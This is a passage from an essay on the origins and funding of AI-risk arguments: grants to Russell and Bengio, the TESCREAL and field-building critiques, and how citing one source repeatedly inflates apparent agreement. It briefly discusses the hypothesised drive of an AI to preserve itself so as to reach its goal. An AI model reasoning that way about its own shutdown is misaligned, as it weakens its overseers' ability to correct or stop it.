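Russell was making the argument before he received the large grants. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), gave $5,555,550 to launch his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which had made him a grant by 2015. Open Philanthropy added $200,000 in 2019 and nearly $12 million in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The three Open Philanthropy grants total about $17.7 million.

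Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly because it considered him already more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any mainstream academic of similar standing. But its money affected what he could do, since it understood that he wouldn't announce such a centre without substantial new funding. They had discussed support several times before the grant, so the prospect of money could have encouraged him to campaign harder around June 2016, when he introduced the coffee robot. But that prospect can't explain why his textbook reported the argument in 2009.

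Bengio's case is less clear because some of the money came before he spoke out. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research in Montreal, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators at his university. The funder hoped more people would come to know a lot about both machine learning and AI risk. It wanted Bengio's students to talk to others in the AI safety community, and expected him to bring his laboratory into that community.

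Bengio didn't raise the alarm until 2023, years after the grant, so the grant seems unlikely to have bought his agreement. Open Philanthropy didn't restrict him to a list of approved projects, though it said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on research it found unpromising. The grant may have kept research on the subject going in his laboratory, so that he could return to it when his view of the technology changed.

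Bengio gave his warnings before donors funded LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop Scientist AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that LawZero had about $30 million in donations when it launched in June 2025. LawZero named donors including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, which is associated with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Decoder described many of them as part of the effective altruism movement. Goldman's *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026) reported that the backers also included the Gates Foundation by January 2026.

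In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). LawZero had earlier reported total funding of just over 35 million US dollars. If the two governments pay in full, most of its money will come from outside the network of donors who worry about extinction.

No grant to Hinton from any of these donors is known, so their money doesn't explain his view.

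| Researcher | When he knew or stated the argument | First known grant from donors worried about AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | In his textbook in 2009, and in his own words in 2014 | By 2015, from the Future of Life Institute |
| Bengio | Probably knew it by January 2017, summarised it in 2019 and argued for it in 2023 | July 2017, from Open Philanthropy |
| Hinton | Stated it in May 2023 | None known |

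### Did a funded community create the concern?

In April 2024 the journal *First Monday* published two papers arguing that a well-funded community has shaped what people believe about AI risk. In one, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community, which sustains itself because recruiting members and producing research reinforce each other. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

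The funding records support part of this account. Open Philanthropy said it was building a field, and it expected Russell's centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it. After the Puerto Rico meeting, Musk pledged $10 million for research. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom's institute helped evaluate the proposals and later received $1.5 million from Musk. People who already accepted the argument therefore helped decide who would be paid to study it.

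The second paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, makes a broader case. It is by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, ideas and donors, have roots in eugenics, and inspired both the race to build human-level AI and the fear of it.

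Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom joined the Extropians' online discussion group in 1996, helped found the World Transhumanist Association a year later, and wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s for an audience of mainly other transhumanists. Yudkowsky also came from the Extropian group, but Russell, Hinton and Bengio did not. Gebru and Torres's account therefore fits the people who made the argument famous much better than the computer scientists who took it up later.

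Critics have replied that the acronym TESCREAL lumps together people who disagree. In a 2023 essay, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory and pointed to the variety of political views within the movements. Two people can share donors and friends without believing the same thing for the same reason.

Another reply is that a belief's history doesn't show whether it is true. Most research fields grow because somebody pays for them, and AI companies spend far more on building AI than charities spend on warning about it. If money distorts judgement, it should also have distorted the judgement of optimists such as LeCun, who worked for Facebook when he dismissed the argument.

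This reply defends the argument but not the use of expert agreement as evidence for it. If funders mainly support researchers who already agree with them, the number of funded researchers who agree is weak evidence for the argument. Ahmed and colleagues can make that point without showing that instrumental convergence is false.

Their case is also stronger if we read it as saying that money amplified the argument, by helping people who already believed it reach a larger audience, rather than that it persuaded new people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers accept the argument, and that everyone gives one public talk a year. Believers then give 10% of the talks. If donors enable 20 of the believers to give ten talks each, believers will give 280 of 1,180 talks, or 24%. To the public, support will seem to have more than doubled, although nobody has changed their mind.

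Russell fits the amplification account well. Hinton's case shows that a believer can benefit from amplification without receiving a grant. In May 2023 he, Bengio and Russell signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had received money from Open Philanthropy. Planting is more plausible for Bengio's students, who were at the start of their careers, than for Bengio. Measuring it would require comparing researchers who received grants with similar ones who narrowly missed out, and nobody appears to have published such a study.

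### How one argument came to look like several

The argument also returned to the rationalist community, where it began. Rationalist writers adopted Russell's slogan, usually as "you can't get the coffee if you're dead", and credit it to him. They use it as a name for the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive. They also state the idea more carefully than he often did, adding that it holds unless designers prevent it, and only for an agent that understands how being switched off would affect its chances of getting the coffee.

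It is easy to see why they use the line, which is short and memorable and comes from a professor whose textbook many AI students have read. But a newcomer who finds it on a rationalist website could easily conclude that the community learned the argument from Russell, who had credited it to Omohundro and Bostrom.

Rationalists also value the support of prominent outsiders. When the 2015 letter appeared, one of them wondered whether the community should avoid signing in large numbers, now that serious people were finally paying attention. Ten years later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares opened their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the one-sentence statement from 2023 and named Hinton and Bengio among its signatories. This was fair, since both men are sincerely concerned and have relevant expertise. But Bengio had attributed the self-preservation argument to the AI safety literature,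 much of which came from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's circles, so safety writers who cite him as confirmation of that argument are partly citing their own literature.

One argument repeated by several writers can look like several independent arguments, much as one news agency report printed in three newspapers can look like three eyewitness accounts. This can happen without any dishonesty, because each writer cites the most authoritative person who agrees, and readers rarely follow the citations back.

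Counting repetitions of one source as independent endorsements can greatly inflate a reader's confidence. If each independent endorsement multiplies the odds that the argument is right by four, three of them would raise a reader's estimate from 20% to 94%, but three repetitions of a single source should raise it only to 50%.
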